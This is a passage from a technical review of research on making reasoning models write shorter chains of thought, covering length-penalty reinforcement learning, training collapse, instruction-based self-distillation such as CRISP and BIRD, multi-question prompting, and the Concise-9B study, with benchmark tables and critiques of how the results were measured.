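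This does little practical harm, because ICR selects answers group by group and never uses the average. The shortest correct answer is usually below its group's mean length anyway. But selecting this way also leaves the method with no built-in stopping point. If the answers with 2,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens were all correct, the correlation would be +0.26, and ICR would still reinforce the 2,000-token answer.

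A more serious problem is that a negative correlation doesn't show that any text is superfluous. The imaginary model that tries one approach after another until one works writes nothing superfluous, but its wrong answers are always the longest. Over many samples, its correlation between length and correctness would be about −0.61, which counts as strong overthinking under the definition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is coarse and can't identify which answers or steps are redundant.

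### Results and the token budget

Wang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over the seven mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| Correctness only | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| ICR | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| Fixed length penalty | 4,311 | 67.6% |
| ShorterBetter | 4,075 | 65.3% |
| Kimi-style penalty | 3,967 | 64.4% |
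| ICR with fixed length penalty | 3,838 | 68.4% |

Most of ICR's reduction in answer length came from rewarding correctness, which alone made answers 35% shorter. ICR brought the reduction to 45%, a further 865 tokens, and raised accuracy by about one point. These differences are reported without error bars.

The Kimi-style penalty shortened answers by another 1,166 tokens compared with ICR, but accuracy was more than seven points lower. Most of the loss was on hard problems. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy fell by 12 points on AIME 2024 and by about one point on GSM8K. Shorter answers might be less accurate under any method, but the last row suggests that how training encourages them also matters. Combining ICR with a fixed penalty that applies only above 4,096 tokens gave slightly shorter answers than the Kimi-style penalty, with accuracy four points higher. The loss of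 accuracy also depends on the model. On DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the Kimi-style penalty shortened answers by 22% relative to correctness-only training and changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

ICR's advantage over the untrained model is harder to interpret, because the tests cut every answer off at 16,384 tokens. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 14,606 tokens on HMMT problems, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0%, and ICR raised this to 53.8%. But in experiments by Huang and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 67.3% on that exam, with answers averaging 18,342 tokens, which is over the limit used here. Much of ICR's apparent gain in accuracy may come from more answers fitting within the limit.

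GSM8K and MATH-500 give a fairer comparison, since fewer answers come near the limit. ICR cut Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers from 1,799 tokens to 713, while accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.1%. On MATH-500, length fell from 4,934 tokens to 2,208 and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 95.0%. The shortening also carried over to three sets of science and general knowledge questions, subjects that Munkhbat and colleagues had not tested. Answers became 42% to 55% shorter, and accuracy rose on two sets and was almost unchanged on the third.

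### Why training for correctness shortened the traces

Even when the reward depends only on correctness, a token limit during training can penalise length. Wang and colleagues limited each training answer to 8,192 tokens. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so training discourages them.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, measured how strong this effect can be. They trained a distilled 1.5B model for correctness alone under three budgets, and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks:

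| Training budget | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

With the largest of these budgets, the answers became 71% shorter and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Accuracy fell more on AIME, which is unsurprising because over 75% of the model's answers to AIME problems had exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500.

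A token budget doesn't always shorten answers. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), training that rewarded only correctness made traces longer, and up to 10.3% of the test answers reached a limit of 4,352 tokens. In the ICR experiments, with an 8,192-token budget, Qwen3-8B's answers became 35% shorter, but the distilled 7B model's answers became only 3% shorter.

The training formula can also favour brevity. Dividing an answer's score evenly among its tokens tends to lengthen wrong answers, but it also reinforces each token of a 200-token correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 2,000-token one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* derives both effects. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that answers tend to shrink when most are correct and grow when most are wrong. It considers the effect small in the standard method, where correct and wrong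 answers roughly balance, and larger in a variant that lets correct answers dominate.

The shortening in Qwen3-8B is thus real, but it isn't clear how much the model would have shortened its answers without a tight budget. The same uncertainty applies to every method in the comparison, because all of them used the same budget in training.

### A limited supply of safe cuts

Wang and colleagues trained with two kinds of length penalty, at three strengths each. The correlation between answer length and correctness began negative and drifted toward zero. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy more for the same saving in length.

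Their explanation is that a model's answers initially contain text that can be dropped safely, and the penalty removes it. Early in training, the longest answers in a group are often failures. Yi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 150 problems from two distilled models, and found that wrong answers were on average 5,500 to 5,900 tokens longer than correct answers to the same question. One of their examples ends in a long string of "Wait"s. Discouraging such answers saves a lot of text and loses nothing. Once they are rare, the remaining differences in length increasingly reflect work that some solutions need, but the penalty still favours shorter answers.

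ShorterBetter's training fits this account. The shortest correct length and the answers' average distance from it both fell steadily, mostly within the first 100 steps. As answers become more similar in length, choosing the shortest from each new group gains less.

Part of the drift could come from truncation. Answers cut off at 8,192 tokens are the longest in their group and count as wrong, so they automatically push the correlation negative. This effect disappears as the model learns to finish within the limit, whether or not its reasoning has changed. *PAEC* (2026) used a 3,072-token limit and reports that about a tenth of answers hit it at first, and that this share then dropped quickly. The correlation is also undefined for groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the calculation counts these groups as zero, the average will move toward zero as they become more common.

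ICR kept the correlation more negative than the penalties did, possibly just because it had shortened the answers less and so had more of the supply left. But adding ICR to the fixed penalty also made the correlation more negative than the fixed penalty alone did, even though the answers were shorter. This supports the view that reinforcing short correct answers keeps brevity and correctness better aligned.

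A zero correlation describes only the answers that a model writes at one point in its training, and further training might make short answers more reliable. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that accuracy loss under a length limit comes mainly from poor optimization. They trained a distilled 7B model with a simple length cut-off. Accuracy fell steadily under standard group training, but after they changed the training procedure, answers became over 70% shorter with no overall loss of accuracy. Length fell quickly at first, then rose as the model learned to use the 4,000 tokens it was allowed. How much a model can shorten its answers without losing accuracy therefore depends partly on how well training teaches it to use the tokens it has left.

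### Collapse

Length penalties can also produce a model that writes very little and gets much of it wrong. Yi and colleagues caused this by changing one detail of ShorterBetter. When a group had no correct answer, they set the target to the length of its shortest answer instead of its average length. Training collapsed within 100 steps, even though they kept the reward for correctness.

The cause is easiest to see in a group where every answer is wrong. With a correctness reward alone, all the scores are equal and the group has no effect on training. If a tiny length penalty is added, the scores differ slightly, and normalization divides those differences by their standard deviation, which is just as tiny. Four wrong answers of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens then get +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is large or a thousand times smaller. Even a tiny penalty therefore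 strongly trains the model to prefer short wrong answers to long ones. If the model then reasons less on hard questions, more groups will be entirely wrong, and the pressure to shorten answers will grow.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested the role of wrong answers in a June 2026 study. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps, always with a bonus for short correct answers, and varied the weight of a length term on wrong ones. The results on MATH-500 were:

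| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, which fits the argument about normalization. But one of the two runs without the term also collapsed. If half of runs collapse regardless of the term, all three would collapse by chance one time in eight. Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses in eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one in six runs without it.

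The count is less convincing because the printed formulas don't match the explanation. In the runs in the table, a wrong answer of $L$ tokens loses $\beta(1 - L/L_{\text{cap}})$, so short wrong answers lose the most, which should make wrong answers longer. Another method that collapsed gives every wrong answer the same score. Either the formulas contain errors or something else caused some of the collapses. A simpler penalty in the same study does penalise long wrong answers more, and that model ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

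The theory also overstates the size of the updates. Lee and colleagues say that the updates grow without limit as the answers in a group approach the same length. But their own formula always gives normalized values of +1 and −1 for two answers, and no value can exceed 3.9 in a group of 16. The updates are still dangerous because they can be full strength while reflecting only length.

When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the bonus for short answers, and normalization inflates those differences in the same way. This may explain the collapse in the run with no length term on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues avoided collapse by ignoring the length of wrong answers, adjusting the bonus to the current length of the model's answers, and weakening it whenever accuracy dropped. The resulting model reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy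 on the hardest of the five levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Even without a collapse, a length penalty on correct answers alone can be too harsh on hard questions. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Dense, Not Long* that wrong answers, which score zero, lower the group's average. In the group of four, the correct answers average 4,000 tokens, but the penalty in effect compares each one with 2,000 because only half the group is correct. The standard gets stricter as fewer answers are correct. With a simple penalty like this, a distilled 1.5B model's GSM8K answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. When the researchers compared correct answers only with each other and weakened the penalty on questions the model often got wrong, answers averaged 1,211 tokens and accuracy was 85.0%.

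*ExpThink* (2026) found a similar problem when long correct answers received no reward. The reward no longer distinguished them from wrong answers, and the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, a November 2026 method, penalizes only the part of a correct answer that extends beyond the length of a shorter correct one from the same group, and only at tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain.

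## Shorter reasoning drawn out by an instruction or a context

Reinforcement learning selects short answers from those a model writes under its ordinary prompt. A different prompt can produce much shorter answers from the start, as few-shot conditioning did for Munkhbat and colleagues. Sang, Xu and colleagues used this effect in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (March 2026) to train long-thinking models with only an instruction to be concise, and later renamed the method CRISP. Other researchers found that models also shorten their reasoning without being asked, for instance when the prompt contains a second question.

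### Distilling an instruction into the model

Distillation usually trains a small model, the student, to match the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, one model plays both roles with different prompts. CRISP gives the teacher the question $x$ and a conciseness instruction $c$, but gives the student only the question. Sang and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction. The plain version calls for a direct solution without elaboration, redundant steps or restating the problem. The careful version adds that hard problems still need case analysis and a final check.

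The student writes an answer $y$. At each position $t$, the student and the teacher both predict the next token from the same preceding text $y_{<t}$, and training minimizes the difference between their predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

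Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $\bar\theta$ for the teacher's, which stay fixed between occasional updates. This form of the KL divergence is called reverse because it averages over the student's predictions and not the teacher's. It is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher would rarely write. Suppose the student has just reached an answer and gives a 60% chance to "Wait" and 40% to stopping, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. The divergence at that position is

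$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

CRISP trains without correct answers, so it can use questions that nobody has solved. But the student also learns from its wrong traces, and if the instruction makes the teacher less accurate, the loss does not correct that.

Every 50 training steps, the teacher receives the student's current parameters. By then the student's reasoning is shorter, and the instruction makes the new teacher's reasoning shorter still. Without these updates, even perfect training would only reproduce the effect of putting the instruction in the prompt.

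### Results with a 30,000-token budget

Sang and colleagues published results for the released CRISP models with a budget of 30,000 tokens and eight answers per question. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, followed by the change in token count relative to the untrained model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Careful instruction in prompt | Plain instruction in prompt | Trained, careful instruction | Trained, plain instruction |
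|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 94.2%, −21.5% | 95.6%, −38.9% | 95.7%, −31.6% | 95.7%, −56.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 74.6%, −9.8% | 74.2%, −20.2% | 75.0%, −17.1% | 72.9%, −32.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 63.7%, −5.3% | 62.1%, −13.9% | 65.8%, −17.5% | 58.8%, −28.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.5% | 59.5%, −30.7% | 56.8%, −29.5% | 58.3%, −17.2% | 58.5%, −36.2% |
| MMLU | 81.9% | 82.8%, −26.8% | 83.0%, −26.8% | 81.2%, −22.4% | 80.9%, −44.7% |

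On MATH-500, training with the plain instruction removed more than half of the tokens without lowering accuracy. On AIME 2025, it removed only 28.4% of them, and accuracy fell from 70.4% to 58.8%, or 28 fewer correct answers out of 240. The instruction alone caused most of that drop, lowering accuracy to 62.1% before any training. So Qwen3-8B can evidently be much briefer on problems it nearly always solves, but its concise answers to harder problems are less reliable.

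Training saved more tokens than the prompt in most cases, and the teacher's update probably explains much of the difference. The released models come from step 99, when the teacher had been updated once. The plain instruction cuts MATH-500 answers by 38.9%. Applying that cut twice would save 63%, not far from the 56.9% that training saved. The same calculation gives 26% for AIME 2025, where training saved 28.4%, but it overestimates the saving on GPQA-Diamond, giving 50% when training saved 36.2%.

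Qwen3-14B showed a similar contrast between benchmarks. With the plain instruction, training raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 93.0% to 96.3% with 56.3% fewer tokens, but its AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 69.2% to 62.9%. The prompt alone again produced most of the gain on MATH-500, raising accuracy to 95.9% with 43.1% fewer tokens.

CRISP also worked outside mathematics, cutting token use by 42% to 51% on DeepPlanning, a test of multi-step planning, without reducing the quality of the plans. In other experiments, general instructions to be concise worked better than explicit token targets.

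### The reported gains of 9 to 16 points

In the first version, Sang and colleagues reported that training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 by 9 to 16 points while cutting the number of tokens by 57% to 59%. The 14B model also gained 10 points on AIME 2024. They concluded that much of what reasoning models write is harmful, because errors compound with every unnecessary token. With 30,000 tokens, however, the 8B model gained nothing on MATH-500, and the 14B model gained 3.3 points there but lost about a point on AIME 2024.

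A lower token limit probably explains much of the discrepancy. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the untrained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the model scored 86.2%. It scored 93.0% with 16,384 tokens in the ICR experiments, and 95.7% with 30,000. As with ICR, shorter answers can score higher simply because more of them fit within the limit.

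An 8,192-token limit doesn't fully explain the original claim, though. When Dong and colleagues reimplemented CRISP under that limit, Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 points rather than the 9 or more originally claimed. Their version shortened the model's answers by only 32%, so it probably prevented fewer truncations. But a 16-point gain also requires a baseline score of 84% or less, which suggests an even tighter limit or a problem with the baseline's grading.

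Grading could have affected the scores of the third model in the 30,000-token tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It scored 71.3% on MATH-500 without training, 80.8% with the plain instruction in its prompt and 82.1% after training. The token limit probably didn't cause the lower score without training, since the same untrained model scored 73.4% with only 8,192 tokens in tests by Dong and colleagues. Their conciseness instruction made no difference to its accuracy. The CRISP instruction may have led the model to present more answers in a form that the grading program recognized.

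### Starting from concise answers

Dong and colleagues see a weakness in how CRISP begins. The teacher only predicts how to continue text that the student has already written. If that text already contains a detour, the teacher can provide a better next token, but it can't show the student how to avoid it.

Their method, BIRD, adds a round of ordinary fine-tuning before distillation. The model answers each training question once with a conciseness instruction in the prompt. The researchers keep the correct answers and fine-tune the model to produce them without the instruction. Distillation then starts from the fine-tuned model, which gives shorter answers. BIRD does need an answer key to identify the correct answers.

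For Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the results were:

| Setting | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2% | 3,099 | 38.3% | 6,230 |
| Instruction in prompt | 89.2% | 2,045 | 50.0% | 5,210 |
| Fine-tuning only | 88.2% | 2,057 | 50.0% | 5,273 |
| CRISP, reimplemented | 89.6% | 2,102 | 53.3% | 4,938 |
| BIRD | 92.0% | 1,115 | 58.3% | 4,067 |

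Fine-tuning on one answer per question, generated with the instruction, had almost exactly the same effect as the instruction itself, even when the prompt no longer included it. This is good evidence that light fine-tuning can turn a style that a model already has into its default. The further reduction from 2,057 to 1,115 tokens came from distillation.

The accuracy gains are less convincing. With 30,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% and 76.2% on these benchmarks in the CRISP tests, well above BIRD's scores here. The average lengths leave out truncated answers. For both training methods, the researchers reported whichever checkpoint had the best ratio of accuracy to the logarithm of length on each benchmark, so they chose checkpoints partly using the test questions.

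### Comparing light and heavy instructions

Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, had a frozen teacher score the student's answers under two instructions, one asking for light thinking (LT) and the other for heavy thinking (HT). In the self-distillation variant, the teacher is a copy of the student from before training. Each token $y_t$ that the student writes gets the score

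$$A_t = \log p_{\text{LT}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{HT}}(y_t)$$

where $p_{\text{LT}}$ and $p_{\text{HT}}$ are the teacher's probabilities for the token under each instruction, given the same question and preceding text. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely. If "Wait" has a 5% chance under the light instruction and 40% under the heavy one, it scores −2.08. If stopping has a 60% chance under the light instruction and 20% under the heavy one, it scores +1.10.

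The researchers tested this on models that handle both images and text, averaging results over nine benchmarks. Self-distillation shortened Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from 1,140 tokens to 520, and its accuracy stayed at 67.3%. A model with 122 billion parameters shortened its answers by only 18%, and its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.7%. The 2B model shortened its answers by 64%, and its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.7%. Before self-distillation, adding the light instruction to the 2B model's prompt had shortened its answers by 31%, with little change in accuracy.

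Ruan and colleagues cite Munkhbat and colleagues' hypothesis to explain these results. The case for it is fairly strong, because the self-distillation variant uses no correct answers, length penalty or other model, and every preference it teaches was already present in the original model under one of the two instructions.

Both instructions were necessary. In an experiment with an 8B teacher and a 2B student, using only the log-probability under the light instruction lengthened answers slightly, from 2,120 tokens to 2,250. Using the difference between the log-probabilities under the two instructions shortened them to 910. This is probably because a log-probability on its own mostly measures how predictable a token is. Routine text can be highly predictable under either instruction, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared part. CRISP's divergence also compares log-probabilities,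 in its case the teacher's with the student's.

### Teachers that can see the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher can also have information that the student lacks, such as a worked solution. This often produces shorter answers, but it can make long-thinking models less accurate. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models this way and tested them on three mathematics competitions with a limit of 38,912 tokens. All five lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points on average.

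The damage depended on the token budget. The trained models matched or outperformed the originals at about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but matched them or fell behind at 32,000 to 38,000. Testing only at a single short budget would have made the training look like an improvement, as may have happened with CRISP.

Kaur and colleagues limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, but this limit alone did not cause the loss. When they distilled an ordinary Qwen3-8B teacher into Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit, the student's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When they also gave the teacher the solution, the student's accuracy instead fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

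The probable mechanism is visible in individual tokens. A teacher that is given the solution has little need to reconsider, so it assigns low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". In one trace that ended in the right answer, the log-probability of "but" was 12.7 lower under the teacher than under the student. After training with the informed 8B teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. Distillation from the uninformed teacher left the rate almost unchanged. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the missing words caused the loss of accuracy.

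Even correct traces can be harmful training data if a model could only write them with the solution in view. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave R1-Distill-7B 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it was right 30% of the time and wrote 13,054 tokens per answer. With a full solution in the prompt, it was right 98% of the time and wrote only 1,873. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested it without help:

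| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

This result limits what a short correct trace can show about a model's abilities. The model wrote the short answers with information that it won't have for a new question. A conciseness instruction is the same for every question, so it can't reveal any particular answer. CRISP's short traces are therefore better evidence of an ability the model already has.

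An instruction to be brief might still remove useful expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 800 of their own traces, generated without such expressions. R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the scores of three other models also fell. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and the two smallest drops were two problems each, but all four models did worse.

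More recent work has tried to distinguish removing redundant text from losing useful reasoning. *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* proposes that, in long traces, an informed teacher is better at identifying redundant text than at supplying improved steps. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review, links the collapse of reasoning to what information the teacher receives, how tokens are weighted and how guidance changes during training.

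### Several questions in one prompt

A model may also become briefer simply because it has more than one question to answer. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, took questions from MATH and measured how much various additions to the prompt shortened the reasoning on the original question:

| Addition to the prompt | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15.1% | 8.5% |
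| An empty question | 17.3% | 14.6% |
| An instruction to be concise | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| The question "1+1=?" | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| A hard question | 49.3% | 45.9% |

Adding a trivial second question shortened the trace about twice as much as asking for brevity did. The difficulty of the second question made little difference, so the shortening wasn't simply a way to reserve tokens for harder work. With eight questions in the prompt, the reduction reached 67.3% for R1-Distill-7B and 63.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

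When R1-Distill-7B answered three test questions at a time, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 60.8% on MATH-500 and from 90.2% to 58.4% on GSM8K. Judging by the training data, many of these failures may have been missing or unreadable answers. Deng and colleagues generated about 24,000 responses to prompts with three questions each, which should have contained about 72,000 answers. They could extract only 51,000, of which 84.9% were correct. The correct answers were therefore about 60% of the expected 72,000, which is close to the accuracy on the test questions, although the training questions were different.

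For training, the researchers kept the shortest correct trace for each question and fine-tuned the model to produce it when given that question alone. About 8,000 examples were enough. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Tokens, shortest ordinary samples | Tokens, ConPress | Accuracy change, ConPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.9% | −48.7% | −0.6 points |
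| R1-Distill-7B | +0.5% | −33.9% | 0.0 points |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.1% | −40.2% | −0.2 points |

Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers to ordinary prompts, the basic method of Munkhbat and colleagues, had almost no effect on these long-thinking models. The same kind of fine-tuning worked well when the samples came from prompts with several questions. These models can therefore reason more briefly than they do in ordinary samples, and sampling with the default prompt would have missed most of that ability.

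Accuracy again fell more on harder problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 34% fewer tokens after ConPress training, and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. ConPress lost less accuracy than CRISP for a similar reduction in tokens, perhaps because it discards wrong answers, but the two were tested on different models. The token limit of about 32,000 may also have helped the trained model, since the original averaged 21,442 tokens per answer.

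ConPress shortened both the search for an answer and the text the model wrote after finding it. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-7B's reasoning before its first correct answer fell from 1,681 tokens to 1,038, and the text after that point fell from 1,320 to 365. On AIME 2025, there was much less text after the answer to remove, and nearly all of the saving came from the reasoning before it.

The shorter style also carried over to science and engineering questions from MMLU. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 36.6% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points, while R1-Distill-7B used 33.1% fewer tokens and lost 1.1 points.

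### Irrelevant text and earlier conversations

Text unrelated to the question can have a similar effect. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five recent models on 400 olympiad-level problems, presenting each problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or as the second question in a conversation about unrelated problems.

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn |
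|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens | 67.8%, 16,415 tokens | 67.0%, 17,404 tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 tokens | 67.0%, 6,252 tokens | 71.0%, 7,530 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 tokens | 64.0%, 11,876 tokens | 69.3%, 19,831 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8%, 23,090 tokens | 80.3%, 19,879 tokens | 82.5%, 21,693 tokens |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 tokens | 70.8%, 23,380 tokens | 72.8%, 30,421 tokens |

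All five models wrote less and were less accurate after the Shakespeare passage. In a closer test with 30 of the problems, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

On GPQA-Diamond, the drop in accuracy that came with shorter reasoning varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer tokens in the second turn of a conversation, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so it must have been able to answer most of those questions with far less reasoning than it normally writes. After the Shakespeare passage, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

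The context mainly reduced the checking that follows a first answer. In Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 traces, the Shakespeare passage shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. With a conversation as the context, the reductions were 5.5% and 21.1%. The model mentioned the passage only briefly, if at all, and its traces showed no sign that it had misunderstood the problem.

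To test whether the context itself suppressed the checking, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones. On the same traces, the model finished its reasoning 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The irrelevant text also reduced the share of continuations containing "wait" from 11% to 5% and raised the model's confidence ratings. A model may therefore stop sooner because the context has made it more confident, not because it has found a more efficient solution.

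Longer reasoning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When Gemma 4 31B had reasoned with the Shakespeare passage in its prompt, the researchers added a request at the end of each trace to check everything again. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage still in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they removed it. They also fine-tuned a 7B model, Olmo 3, on examples with irrelevant context so that it would keep reasoning at its usual length. In long conversations, its MATH-500 traces grew from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, but its accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with 96.1% for the same fine-tuned model on isolated problems. Irrelevant context evidently makes reasoning less effective as well as shorter, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy.

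## What training on short answers removes: the Concise-9B study

ConPress training and irrelevant context both reduced the text that models wrote after reaching a first answer, but accuracy mostly held with ConPress and fell with irrelevant context. To tell how much of that text a model can do without, researchers need to know where in each trace the answer settles. Alexander Boesgaard Lorup measured this in *Concise-9B* (November 2026), before and after fine-tuning the long-thinking model Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct answers. The fine-tuned model, Concise-9B, wrote about a third less with almost the same accuracy, and most of the thinking it dropped had come after the answer settled. However, it solved fewer of the longest competition problems, and the same fine-tuning method barely shortened the answers of another developer's model.

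### The 2024 analysis of repeated solutions

Chen and colleagues had looked for this kind of text in 2024 by reading the traces. They defined a solution as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer, and used Llama-3.3-70B to divide the responses into solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote two to four solutions per response. Both models wrote more on easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

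The first solution was nearly always correct if any was, so the researchers scored each response by how early the correct answer appeared:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{tokens up to the first correct answer}}{\text{tokens in the whole response}}$$

A response with no correct answer scores zero, and a model's score is the average over all its responses. QwQ once answered 2 plus 3 with 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution took 39 of those tokens, so the response scores 4.3%. On MATH-500, QwQ scored 52.3%. It got 93% of the problems right, so its correct responses reached the answer about 56% of the way through on average.

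Chen and colleagues then tried to train the extra solutions away. They sampled ten answers to each training problem from QwQ. The shortest correct answers averaged 1,051 tokens, the greedy answers 1,435 and the longest 2,259. They used the shortest answers for ordinary fine-tuning, and also for SimPO preference training with the longest answers as the negative examples. In two further versions, they cut the preferred answer after its first or second correct solution. The results on MATH-500 were:

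| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Fine-tuning on the shortest answer | 93.2% | 2,360 |
| Preference for the shortest answer | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| Preference for an answer cut after one correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Preference for an answer cut after two correct solutions | 92.8% | 1,331 |

Fine-tuning shortened answers by only 2%, although the training answers were 27% shorter than the greedy ones. Cutting answers after one correct solution reduced length by 58% but lowered accuracy by two points, and keeping a second solution recovered most of that loss. The second solution often checked the first by the same approach, so some of this checking may have been useful, though the difference in accuracy is only nine problems out of 500.

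*Correct, Concise and Complete* later used the same idea in a reward. It reduced the reward for a correct response by the share of tokens that came after the first correct answer. Reinforcement learning with this penalty made Qwen3-8B's responses 24% shorter on average, and accuracy fell by about one point.

### Two rounds of selection

Lorup returned to plain fine-tuning, with the same kind of shortest-correct selection that Munkhbat and colleagues used. The training pool contained about 7,750 distinct problems from GSM8K, MATH, the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the science benchmark GPQA. Each of two rounds drew 3,000 entries from it:

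1. The current model writes four samples per problem, with a budget of 8K (about 8,000) tokens each.
2. It also makes two synthesis passes, in which it sees parts of the four samples and works out the answer again.
3. Selection keeps the two shortest samples that are correct and finished within the budget, plus some of the correct synthesis passes.
4. The model trains on the selected text for one epoch.

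Each round took about an hour of training on one GPU. The two rounds kept 8,920 training examples, 9% of which were synthesis passes. Lorup favored synthesis passes for problems where the samples disagreed or the majority was wrong, so they may have helped protect accuracy. He didn't train a version without them, so their contribution is unknown.

The 8K budget also made the selection stricter than just picking the two shortest of four samples. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16,000 tokens per trace on the problems Lorup used for development. On problems that need traces of that length, most samples would exceed the budget and be excluded before selection. The selected examples averaged only about 3,300 tokens, and none exceeded 8K, so the model had no examples of longer reasoning to learn from.

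### Forced readouts and slack

Lorup used forced readouts, which work much like the cuts that Zhai and colleagues made, to find where an answer settles. After every 2,048 thinking tokens, he closed the thinking and had the model complete a cue for the final answer. The last readout came at least 1,024 tokens before the end of the trace. Each readout uses about 48 tokens and leaves the original trace unchanged.

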